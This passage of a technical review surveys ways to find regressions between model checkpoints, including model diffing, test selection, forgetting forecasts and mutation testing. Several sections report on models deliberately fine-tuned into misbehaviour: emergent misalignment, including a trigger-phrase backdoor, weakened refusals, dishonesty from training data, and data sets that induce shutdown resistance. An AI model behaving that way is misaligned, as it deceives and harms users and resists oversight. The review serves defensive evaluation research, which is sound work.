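Kassem and colleagues tested MNEME in three scenarios, comparing it with random guesses and with GPT-4o. GPT-4o predicted the side effects from the subject of the fine-tuning, without examining either model.

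| Scenario | What MNEME had to match | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models unlearn knowledge useful for weapons | Subjects that got worse on MMLU | 92–98% | Well below MNEME | 47% |
| Qwen coding model fine-tuned on insecure code | Subjects that got worse on MMLU-Pro | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| The same Qwen model | Harmful features | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 fine-tuned on ten examples of total obedience | Harmful features | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
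| Llama 2 fine-tuned on ordinary instructions | Harmful features | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to lost abilities because they cover subjects on which a model got worse. MNEME scored 92.2% for the Qwen model because most subjects were unaffected and it correctly left them out. It found only 63% of the affected subjects, compared with 50% for random guesses and 46% for GPT-4o, a much smaller lead than in the table. The baselines' figures in the table are consistent only if the calculation left out unaffected subjects, so they are not comparable with 92.2%.

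The three rows on harmful features have a different flaw, which is that they give detection rates without false alarm rates. The published precision and F1 scores imply that every feature in the calculation was one MNEME should have flagged, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Flagging features by coin toss would score about 50%, which is what the random baseline got. In the last row, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than MNEME when given only the type of fine-tuning.

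### Delta-Crosscoder and its ten models

Some of the same researchers later changed the crosscoder itself. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that the two models do not share. They also add a term to the training loss that makes those features account for the difference between the models' activations:

‖(b − a) − (W_new − W_old)z‖²

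Here W_old and W_new contain the two models' directions, and the strengths of all shared features are set to zero, so the crosscoder can no longer reduce this part of the error by improving those features. Kassem and colleagues strengthen the signal further by running both models on 200,000 answers, half written by the old model and half by the new one, because text from the fine-tuned model is more likely to contain traces of its training.

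Researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately given an unusual behaviour. Six gave harmful advice after narrow training on finance, medicine or extreme sports. Two stated a false claim as fact, for example about the right oven temperature for cakes. One gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it, and one showed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each organism, the researchers examined the three features that seemed most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if the effects of steering with a feature, together with the texts that activated it most, linked it to the known behaviour.

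Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten model organisms, and the next-best crosscoder on six. With so few organisms, that gap could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the same method succeeded on all four organisms where their results differed.

Results of quite different strength also met the criterion. Steering an ordinary model with the main feature from the harmful-advice models made it give harmful advice. In the cat model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general questions, and in the original model it produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. In a stricter check, they gave GPT-5.2 the activating texts and steered answers without naming the behaviour, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It scored about as well as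 the published results for the Activation Difference Lens, an older activation method, except on the cat model, where the older method did better.

Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for its closest rival, but they count an organism as a false positive when a method misses its behaviour. The rates therefore only restate that Delta-Crosscoder found the behaviour in all ten organisms and its rival in six. To test for actual false alarms, they compared Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy. Every feature reserved for differences stayed within 0.01 of the neutral value of 0.5, and none passed the steering check. This result is useful, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations.

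All ten organisms had gained a behaviour, and the researchers looked only at features that were stronger in the fine-tuned model. A checkpoint that has lost the ability to convert units might instead have a feature that has weakened. We therefore can't infer much from the ten successes about how often Delta-Crosscoder would find a lost skill.

### Do activations reveal more than outputs?

Activation methods take more work than plain comparison, so they should find something it misses. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) partly tests whether they do. The simple method has a language model list the differences between paired answers to 1,000 real user prompts, then groups and summarises them. The activation method feeds the same answers to a third model and compares how often each of that model's sparse features is active. The two methods did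 about equally well at describing differences that held up on new prompts. The simple method usually gave more general descriptions, such as "uses tables" where the activation method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

Both methods work from the written answers, however, so the study does not show whether a crosscoder that examines the compared models' own activations would do better. Kempf and colleagues included a Gemma model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, because it never appeared explicitly in the answers. Examining the activations might have revealed it, but the researchers did not try this.

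*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that each model gives to every possible next token before choosing one. The method runs both models on ordinary web text, records which tokens' scores rose most from fine-tuning at each position, and lists the tokens that come up most often. A model trained on false claims about baking gave higher scores to "cake" even in unrelated passages, where it might never have written the word.

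Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between the models' activations and translates it into words. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens in every setting, including when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as special text. A GPT-5 agent that could question both models also identified the training subject more accurately when given Diff Mining's token list. On models with many planted biases, a single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

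In this comparison, the scores at the final step were more informative than activations from inside the network. But Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with only one activation method, which was not a crosscoder. They also cite an argument that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually readable traces, which would make all these methods look better than they would on an ordinary update.

### Access, cost and false alarms

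A company that rents a model from a vendor can usually compare only the model's answers. A developer with both checkpoints on its own machines can use any of the methods, so cost matters more in choosing among them.

| What is compared | Access needed | Main work for each pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (Pope and colleagues) | Text from both models | 16,000 to 82,000 answers per collection of prompts, then about $0.09 per hypothesis for the other models |
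| Next-token scores (Kocher and colleagues) | Scores from both models, which must split text into the same tokens | Running both models on ordinary text |
| Activations (MNEME, Delta-Crosscoder) | The inside of both models | Training a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, then interpreting its features |

The 200 hypotheses in one full comparison by Pope and colleagues cost $0.09 each, or about $18 in total, excluding the computing needed to generate the answers. A developer could afford to repeat this for every serious release candidate. Training a new crosscoder each time takes more resources and is easier to justify when the developer suspects a change that the answers do not show.

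False alarms are harder to compare because researchers define them differently. Pope and colleagues use a correction that limits how many hypotheses pass by chance, but it doesn't filter out real but harmless differences, which every round of fine-tuning produces. For example, Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The finding is correct, but many developers would have no reason to act on it.

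Comparing two checkpoints that differ only in their random seed would show a developer how many differences to expect when nothing important has changed.

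## Can the update itself show which behaviours to retest?

Comparing two checkpoints takes thousands of answers, and somebody has to judge the differences. If developers knew which behaviours an update could affect, they could test those first and perhaps leave out the rest. Programmers get the equivalent information for code from change impact analysis, which starts from the edit.

### Test selection in ordinary software

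When a programmer edits the rounding function in a billing program, a tool traces the effects through a dependency graph, which maps the calls and shared data between functions. It then selects the tests that ran any affected part of the program last time.

| Test | What it runs | Selected? |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice for three items | Invoice, total, rounding | Yes |
| Partial refund | Refund, rounding | Yes |
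| Monthly sales report | Report, which reads stored invoice totals | Yes |
| Login with a wrong password | Password check | No |

The sales report never calls the rounding function, but it reads totals that were calculated using that function. A tool that traced only calls would miss this dependency.

The programmer can skip the login test because it would run the same instructions on the same data as before, so its result cannot change. Software engineers call a selection method safe if it never leaves out a test whose result the edit could change. This requires a complete map and a program that always gives the same output for the same input.

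### What could replace the dependency graph?

A language model uses largely the same weights for all its tasks, so the programmer's rule would select every test. Version histories do not help much either. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) classified more than 200,000 recorded changes to models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Its categories, such as model structure and parameter tuning, identify the part of a project that changed but not the behaviours affected.

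Even a tiny weight change can reverse an answer when two options are nearly tied, so the size of the change does not limit its effect. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) tried penalising movement away from the old weights and, separately, mixing the old model's answers into the training. With either method, 6.5% to 20.4% of the model's decisions on subjects other than the one being trained still changed.

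*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) reports almost no relationship between how much fine-tuning damages old material and how closely that material resembles the fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, OLMo-1B, separately on 85 tasks and measured how much worse it became at predicting documents from its original training data. This decline had a correlation of −0.05 with similarity of wording. Even the dot product of the gradients, which predicts the effect of a single small training step, had a correlation of only 0.06 with the decline after a full round of fine-tuning.

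Training a model on one question can also change its answer to another for reasons unrelated to their meaning. *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) gives an example in which a model was trained to correct a wrong answer about public relations research. The training made it fail to judge correctly whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are duplicates.

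The correction had lowered the model's scores for the words "not" and "duplicates". This made no difference to the public relations question, where neither word was a plausible answer. Although the two questions have no obvious connection, part of the change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the two words had been almost tied. The score for "duplicates" fell from −2.23 to −2.63 and the score for "not" from −2.30 to −2.56, so the model switched to "not", the wrong answer.

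### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found a much larger effect outside the training subject. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises in which the assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. When they asked it open questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

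The control conditions show why a description of the training data is not enough. One control model was trained on similar insecure code, but in each example the user requested the insecure code for a computer security class. A second was trained on secure code, and a third on answers that complied with harmful requests. All three gave misaligned answers to the eight questions less than 1% of the time. An impact analysis based only on the code would have treated the two sets of insecure code as the same update.

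A test can also miss the change if it lacks the right prompt. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It then gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the effect with different data, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights.

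Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven across test questions. They also report that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This could help a developer decide which questions to ask first.

These researchers chose their data to cause or study harm, but a similar side effect has occurred by accident. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills. The dataset made the model more dishonest, which was discovered after deployment.

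Harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

The loss does not always happen. When Usama and Qadir trained two newer models on 2,000 medical questions, the models' refusal decisions changed on only 1.4% to 2.1% of 720 unsafe prompts. Rerunning the unchanged models changed 0.3% to 1.0% of these decisions. Since harmless-looking data can have either result, refusal tests belong in every run, whatever the subject of the update.

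### Forecasting which examples a model will forget

The behaviours that past updates broke may be a better guide to what to retest than the content of the new update. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren collected questions that models with 400 million to 3 billion weights got wrong. They fine-tuned a model on one of these questions at a time, then checked which of 3,600 examples from 36 earlier tasks had gone from right to wrong. A small network learned to predict which examples the model would forget, using the text of the question, the text of the example and how often the model had forgotten that example before.

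They report F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of predicted losses that are real) with recall R (the share of real losses that the forecast predicts):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For FLAN-T5 Large with all its weights fine-tuned, the network predicted which examples the model would forget with an F1 of 51.5%. If precision and recall were equal, that would mean it missed about half of the forgotten examples. A simple rule, that examples forgotten often before would be forgotten again, scored 48.4%. The network's lead was larger on BART0, an older model, where it scored 67.2% against 55.8%. On kinds of task not in its training data, its score for BART0 fell to about 50%. Recall also dropped as the researchers made successive corrections, because the model forgot more examples than the network predicted.

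Their other study, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting*, forecasts the effect of learning a whole task. Jin and Ren made a table with a row for each fine-tuning task and a column for each old example. They then approximated the forgetting z of example j after task i:

zᵢⱼ ≈ αᵢβⱼ

Here α measures how much forgetting a task causes and β how easily the model forgets an example. This product alone explained more than half of the variation in forgetting for the OLMo models, and adding two more products of the same form raised the share to at least 69%. The pattern was more complex in newer and more capable models. On 19 tasks, three products explained over 88% of the variation for Pythia, an older family, but about 65% for OLMo 2.

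To forecast forgetting for a new task, a developer fine-tunes the model on it, measures forgetting on 30 old examples and uses results from earlier tasks to estimate forgetting on the other old examples. The best F1 scores were 58% for tasks similar to earlier ones and 44% for different ones, while random guessing scored 6.4%. If precision and recall were equal, the forecasts would miss 42% and 56% of the forgotten examples, respectively.

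A simpler model that adds one number for the task to one for the example did almost as well, at 56% and 44%. Most of the forecast's accuracy therefore comes from knowing which examples are fragile, rather than what the model learned from the update.

The method requires the old training data, the model's weights and records from dozens of earlier rounds of fine-tuning, so it suits a developer rather than a vendor's customer. Jin and Ren use it to choose old examples to mix into the next round of training, where a wrong forecast does little harm. It can help decide which tests to run first, but its miss rates are too high to justify skipping any.

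### Warning signs in the models' answers

Once both checkpoints exist, measurements taken as they answer questions may help predict regressions. Sheng and Lu tested this on five updates to open models, such as Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, with multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions. For each question that the old model got right, they tried to predict whether the new model would get it wrong (a negative flip). The measurements they used included the new model's confidence, how differently the two models rated the same text, and how much their activations differed.

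They measured each signal by its AUC (also called AUROC), which is the chance that it ranks a flip above a non-flip. The new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, but only 0.57 to 0.68 on a hard mathematics benchmark. On programming tasks, comparing the probabilities the two models assigned to the same answer improved the prediction more often than the other signals did, but not for every update. Combining signals rarely worked better than using the best single signal.

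Those scores apply only if somebody has already marked the old model's answers. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, including those the old model had got wrong, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. Low confidence probably also picks out questions that both models get wrong.

Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In three examples they describe, the better of two signals caught only 40%, 31% and 29% of the flips. In one of them, the other signal caught none. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer choosing beforehand would probably do worse.

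These signals require internal probabilities that vendors often withhold. Both models must also process every question, so the signals cannot reduce the number of tests a developer runs, although they could help decide which answers a person checks first. The old model's confidence is available before the update, but its usefulness varied just as much, from 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.44 to 0.64 on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

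### Reading the training data

MNEME needs the new checkpoint, but some methods try to predict the effect of training before it happens. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tells a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it. It subtracts the model's average activations in the second case from those in the first to get a direction for the trait, called a persona vector. It then measures how much further the training answers lie along this direction than the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the gap is large, training on the data may strengthen the trait.

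Chen and colleagues tested vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination on two models with seven or eight billion weights. The further fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model then showed that trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. However, movement along the other traits' vectors also correlated with it, at 0.34 to 0.86, so the measure partly reflects a general change in the model. The method requires the old model's weights and the training data. It covers only traits for which somebody has made a vector, so a low reading for sycophancy does not justify skipping a test of the model's answers about drug doses.

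Another approach is to have a person or a language model read the data and guess which behaviours it will change. To make this difficult, Ye and colleagues searched automatically for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that would make a small model show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Their main search method favoured sets whose effect other models failed to predict. In one of the 6,575 resulting sets, the examples were everyday questions with no connection to distress, but the model trained on them responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

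Twenty-one machine-learning researchers each read eight of the sets and chose from the list of behaviours. They named a behaviour that the set caused 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 86% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 50% of the time because many sets caused several of the behaviours. The model's score is also inflated because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the sets caused. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers scored 21%, the model 57% and guessing 12.5%.

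The effects of ordinary training data are probably easier for a developer to predict than those of sets selected for being surprising. But the developer would not have a list of eight possible effects. Ye and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to suggest four side effects of each set without giving it a list, and for 19% of the sets, none of the suggestions matched the intended behaviour.

About 72% of the sets also caused the behaviour in all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried, although some effects disappeared when they repeated the training. Reading the data requires no access to the model, and a plausible prediction is a good reason to add a test. A test should not be removed just because no one thought of a side effect it might catch.

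### Declaring where an update may act

A developer can also declare in advance which inputs an update may affect, for example medical questions, and then check whether it affected any others. Usama and Qadir call this limit a declared change envelope. Before training, the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the envelope so that nobody can change it later. After training, both checkpoints answer the same questions. Every decision that changes outside the envelope counts as leakage, even if it is an improvement, so nobody needs to know the right answers.

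Usama and Qadir fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model. The training data was 2,000 medical questions, 2,000 legal questions, or 2,000 news articles with a new rule for filing science and technology stories under business. They then tested the models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from eleven domains.

| Update | Model | Decisions changed outside the region | Share of all changes that fell inside it | Change in accuracy outside (points) |
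|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 |
| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 |
| Legal | Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 |
| Legal | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 |
| News filing | Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 |
| News filing | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 |

A developer who retested only medical questions after the Qwen medical update would have missed two-thirds of the changed decisions. Average accuracy on the other subjects rose by 1.1 points, so it would not have revealed the regressions. But 7.7% of decisions on those subjects switched between right and wrong, with about 3.3% becoming wrong and 4.4% becoming right. By comparison, rerunning an unchanged model with a different batch size changed fewer than 1% of decisions.

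The news update leaked so much because it made the model more likely to choose option C on any subject. The training articles always listed the categories in the same order, with business as option C. More than 80% of the decisions that changed outside the region switched to C. Shuffling the options during training cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

Usama and Qadir also tried to predict which decisions would change outside the region. A language model's judgement of whether a question fell within the update's scope performed close to chance, as did similarity to the training data, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.58. The old model's lack of confidence scored 0.86 to 0.91 for the medical and legal updates, but 0.64 for the news rule. A pilot run worked best, scoring 0.85 to 0.96 on seven of eight combinations of model and update. For this, they trained a low-compute version of the update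 for a quarter of the steps, recorded which decisions it changed, and used those changes to predict the rest.

To reduce the leakage itself, they added a penalty during training for departing from the old model's answers:

loss = task loss + β × KL(old answers ‖ new answers)

KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are on a separate set of unmarked questions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, leakage for the six updates in the table fell to between 1.6% and 5.2%. A sequential test then certified, after 200 to 1,750 questions, that leakage was below 5% for penalty-trained versions of all six updates. None of the versions trained without the penalty passed.

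Of the four approaches, only this one limits the risk of wrongly declaring an update contained, and it needs just the two models' decisions on a representative sample. But under a 5% limit, all the changed decisions could still concern one subject. In one experiment, Usama and Qadir taught 400 false facts to Qwen while applying the penalty. Only 5.3% of decisions outside the region changed overall, but about 90% changed in one group of related questions. A certificate therefore cannot justify skipping tests of any important behaviour, unless the developer certifies that behaviour separately.

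The method also fails on open-ended conversation. Rerunning the unchanged models with a different batch size altered the substance of 11% to 21% of their replies, so no update could pass a 5% limit.

### How many regressions would a smaller suite miss?

None of these studies removed tests from a suite and counted the regressions that the smaller suite missed. Engineers have measured this for ordinary software. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica et al., 2019) describes a system at Facebook that was trained on past test results to select tests for each code change. It halved the cost of testing and still reported over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes.

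Usama and Qadir's figures allow a rough estimate of how many changed decisions a developer would miss by retesting only some questions after a medical update to Qwen, a language model. The update changed about 12% of Qwen's decisions. To keep changes in the untested part below 5%, the developer would have to retest between 19% and 40% of the questions. If 5% of the decisions in the untested part changed, the developer would miss between a quarter and a third of all the changed decisions. Some of the missed changes would be improvements or harmless.

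A developer could measure the miss rate by running the full suite for several updates and recording which tests a forecast would have skipped. If ten updates caused 40 regressions and six of them appeared only in skipped tests, the reduced suite would have missed 15%. Until the developer has these figures, the forecasts are most useful for choosing which tests to run first, so that a bad checkpoint fails early.

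## How are faults injected into a neural network?

Developers need known regressions to measure how many a test suite misses. Documented ones are rare, so developers can create their own by injecting faults.

The term fault injection covers several practices. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for both mutation tests and simulated hardware failures. Researchers who plant a behaviour in a language model are also injecting a fault, but their purpose is to score a detection method.

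| Practice | What the researcher changes | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault injection | Numbers inside the computer while the model runs | How much damaged hardware affects the output |
| Mutation testing | The training process or the finished weights | How many faults a test set detects |
| Planting a behaviour | The training data or prompt, to give the model one chosen behaviour | Whether a detection method finds that behaviour |

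Hardware fault injection simulates accidents such as a high-energy particle flipping a bit in a graphics processor. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in the weights and activations of three open language models as they worked on 13 tasks, including mathematics and programming. The models were most vulnerable while reading the prompt and producing the first token, on which all later tokens depend. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, sort the outcomes of such faults into no effect, a changed output without warning, and a crash. These experiments measure the effect of a fault on the model and do not score any tests, so they do not show whether a test suite would catch a silent regression caused by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changes a model differently from a stray particle, which flips a bit at random,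 because it shifts many weights together in a direction that depends on the training data.

### Faults before and after training

Mutation testing scores the tests. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks with 16 mutation operators, which are rules for making a faulty copy of the network, called a mutant. Eight operators change the training data or the program that builds the network, so the developer has to retrain the network to obtain the mutant. The other eight change the trained model directly, which avoids retraining. The table combines examples from DeepMutation and later tools.

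| When | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data | Delete some examples, duplicate them or add noise |
| Before training | Labels | Label some pictures of a 3 as an 8 |
| Before training | Hyperparameters (settings of the training process) | Take smaller training steps or stop training early |
| Before training | Loss | Replace the formula that measures the model's errors |
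| After training | Weights | Add random noise or shuffle the weights of a neuron |
| After training | Neurons | Block a neuron's output or invert it |
| After training | Layers | Remove a layer or duplicate it |

Ma and colleagues say they designed their operators to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human mistakes directly. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) instead derives 35 operators from three studies of real faults that developers had reported on GitHub and StackOverflow or described in interviews. It implements 24 of them, all of which act before training. It leaves out mistakes that make the program crash, because any test would catch those. The remaining faults, such as too little training data or a badly chosen loss, produce a model that runs normally but performs worse.

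Some of these faults are still very easy to detect. When Humbatova and colleagues changed the loss of a network that recognises speakers by their voices, an average of 79% of the training recordings went from being classified correctly to incorrectly. When they used wrong labels instead, the figure was 6%. A mutant as obvious as the one with the changed loss is of little use for judging a test set, since almost any test would expose it.

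### Killing a mutant when training is random

In ordinary software, a test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Ma and colleagues kept this rule for individual test items, but a large test set nearly always contains at least one item that the mutant gets wrong. They therefore score a test set by the fraction of classes on which it exposes the mutant's errors. If a classifier of handwritten digits has ten classes, and the test set exposes errors on seven of them, the test set scores 7/10 for that mutant. The overall mutation score is the average over all mutants.

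DeepMutation's rule does not allow for randomness in training. If a developer retrains an unaltered network, the new version will also get some items wrong that the first one got right, as Yan and colleagues found with ResNet. A test set could therefore appear to detect a fault when there was none.

Humbatova and colleagues instead train the original 20 times and the mutant 20 times, then compare the two groups' accuracies on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if the difference is statistically significant (p below 0.05) and the effect size, Cohen's d, is at least 0.5:

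d = (average accuracy of originals − average accuracy of mutants) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of accuracy among models of the same kind. Suppose the originals average 90.0%, the mutants average 89.6%, and s is 0.5 points. Then d is 0.8 and p is about 0.02, so the test set kills the mutant. If the mutants averaged 89.8%, d would be 0.4 and p about 0.2, and the mutant would survive.

Training hundreds of models can make even a tiny difference statistically significant, and the effect size requirement prevents such a difference from counting as a kill. With 20 models of each kind, the requirement has little influence because a difference must reach a d of about 0.6 to be significant.

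The rule compares average accuracy, so a developer looking for silent regressions should apply it separately to each important behaviour and correct for multiple comparisons, for example with Holm's method.

### A score over a range of fault sizes

Many faults can vary in strength. Deleting 1% of the training data may do nothing, while deleting 99% ruins the model. DeepCrime searches for the weakest fault that a test set can detect. It starts by deleting 99% of the data and, if the test set detects the fault, tries about 50%. It then keeps halving the remaining range until it knows the threshold to within about five percentage points. The search tries six strengths and trains 20 mutants at each, for a total of 120.

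Some faults are too weak for any test to detect, so the mutation score needs a reference. DeepCrime uses the training data, on the assumption that a model is most sensitive to faults on the examples it learned from. The score is the range of fault strengths detected with both the test data and the training data, divided by the range detected with the training data.

Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPMETIS*, give an example in which the training data kill the mutant once 10% of the data is missing, but the test data only from 25%. The strongest fault is still a deletion of 99%, so:

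mutation score = (0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.10) = 0.74 / 0.89 = 0.83

The score for a whole test set is the average over all the operators.

The score gives every fault strength equal weight, however unlikely that strength is in practice, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that the tests catch 83% of real faults. A test set that detected nothing until half the training data was missing would still score 0.49 / 0.89 = 0.55. Release tests are most likely to miss small faults, so the detection threshold, 25% in this example, is often more informative than the score.

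Developers can use surviving mutants to decide where to add tests. Riccio and colleagues built DeepMetis, a tool that generates these tests automatically. It alters existing inputs, for example by bending the curves of a handwritten digit, and keeps those that the original models get right and the mutants get wrong. The new inputs improved the test sets' ability to detect mutants by 63% on average. When the researchers withheld one mutant from the search, the enlarged test set still detected it 82% of the time. All these mutants came from DeepCrime, so the result shows that the new tests can detect other injected faults, but they may not detect accidental ones.

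### How likely is a kill?

Even with 20 trainings of each model, the verdict from DeepCrime's rule can depend on which 20 the developer happens to get. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) trained 200 normal digit classifiers and 200 more for each of five amounts of deleted training data. They repeatedly drew 20 normal models and 20 trained on reduced data at random, and applied the rule to them.

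| Training data deleted | Share of comparisons that killed the mutant |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

When about a tenth of the data was missing, the two possible verdicts were almost equally likely. DeepCrime's search relies on one verdict at each strength, so two developers with the same data and test set could find different thresholds and report different mutation scores.

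Tambon and colleagues also count the 6% in the first row as a flaw, but a test at the 5% level should raise false alarms at about that rate. The figures in the middle rows are also normal for a test with too little data to detect a small effect reliably. Training more models of each kind would make the verdicts more consistent.

Tambon and colleagues propose reporting the probability of a kill instead of a single verdict. They treat each comparison of 20 models with 20 others as a coin toss that gives a kill with an unknown probability π. If every value of π is equally plausible at the start, then after k kills in N comparisons, Bayes' rule gives this distribution:

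π ~ Beta(k + 1, N − k + 1)

With 45 kills in 100 comparisons, the average of this distribution is 46/102, or 0.45, and π probably lies between about 0.35 and 0.55. If the comparisons reuse the same models, they are not independent, so this range is too narrow. Tambon and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the trained models and average the results.

A kill probability of 0.45 means that the test set can detect the fault but often misses it, and a verdict of "killed" alone would omit this. Estimating the probability requires many trained models, which is practical for a digit classifier but not for a large language model.

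### Cost and sensitivity

DeepCrime already takes a lot of computation without this refinement. Humbatova and colleagues tried 670 versions of their faults on five small systems, including a film recommender and a network that steers a simulated car. Each version required 20 training runs, for a total of 13,400.

Mutating a trained model takes much less compute, but the results can be erratic. In one example from *MUFF* (Kim, Humbatova et al., 2025), applying a neuron-inverting operator twice to the same digit classifier produced two mutants whose accuracies differed by 44 points.

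The MuFF tool makes gentler changes after training. It multiplies a small share of the weights by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1, so they shrink but never change sign. One of its two operators picks weights throughout the network, and the other picks neurons and shrinks only their outgoing weights. MuFF then searches for a λ just large enough for the mutant to be killed, and makes more copies of the mutant until its average accuracy is stable.

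Researchers compare such tools by their sensitivity, meaning how far the mutation score falls when they weaken the test set:

sensitivity = (score of strong test set − score of weak test set) / score of strong test set

Humbatova and colleagues made the weak test set for a digit classifier by removing every image on which the model was less than fully confident. DeepCrime's mutation score fell from 1.00 to 0.12, a sensitivity of 88%. The score from DeepMutation++, a later version of DeepMutation, fell only from 0.059 to 0.051, a sensitivity of 14%, so a developer using that tool would hardly have noticed that the test set had lost its hardest images. The two tools calculated their scores differently, which may explain part of the gap.

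Kim and colleagues removed this difference by using DeepCrime's definition for every tool. They also added MuFF's search for barely detectable faults to DeepMutation++. The table shows averages over four models.

| Tool | When it injects faults | Time to generate one mutant | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMutation++ | After training | 23 seconds | 17% |
| MuFF | After training | 5.7 minutes | 77% |
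| DeepCrime | Before training | 5.7 hours | 52% |

On average, MuFF was about 61 times faster than DeepCrime, and its sensitivity was 25 points higher. The speedup ranged from 6 times for the digit classifier to 132 times for a model that estimates where an eye is looking.

The difference in sensitivity is less certain. Four of MuFF's eight results, one for each combination of operator and model, are exactly 100%. Kim and colleagues assign this value whenever the search finds usable mutants with the strong test set but none with the weak one. In a preliminary trial, this sometimes happened because the mutants were unstable, not because the weak test set had missed them. The averages also leave out many DeepCrime operators that produced no stable, killable mutant, particularly on the eye model. Sensitivity compares only test sets, so it does not show whether shrinking random weights resembles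 a mistake that could happen in practice.

### Using fewer mutants

Another way to save time is to train only the most useful mutants. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, select them by two measures. Resistance is high if a mutant is hard to kill and the test items that kill it rarely kill other mutants:

resistance = (1 − S) × (1 − C)

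Here S is the average chance that a test item kills the mutant. C is the average chance that an item which kills it also kills mutants in general. If S is 0.1 and C is 0.3, resistance is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The other measure, realism, is the overlap between the items that expose the mutant and those that expose a real fault.

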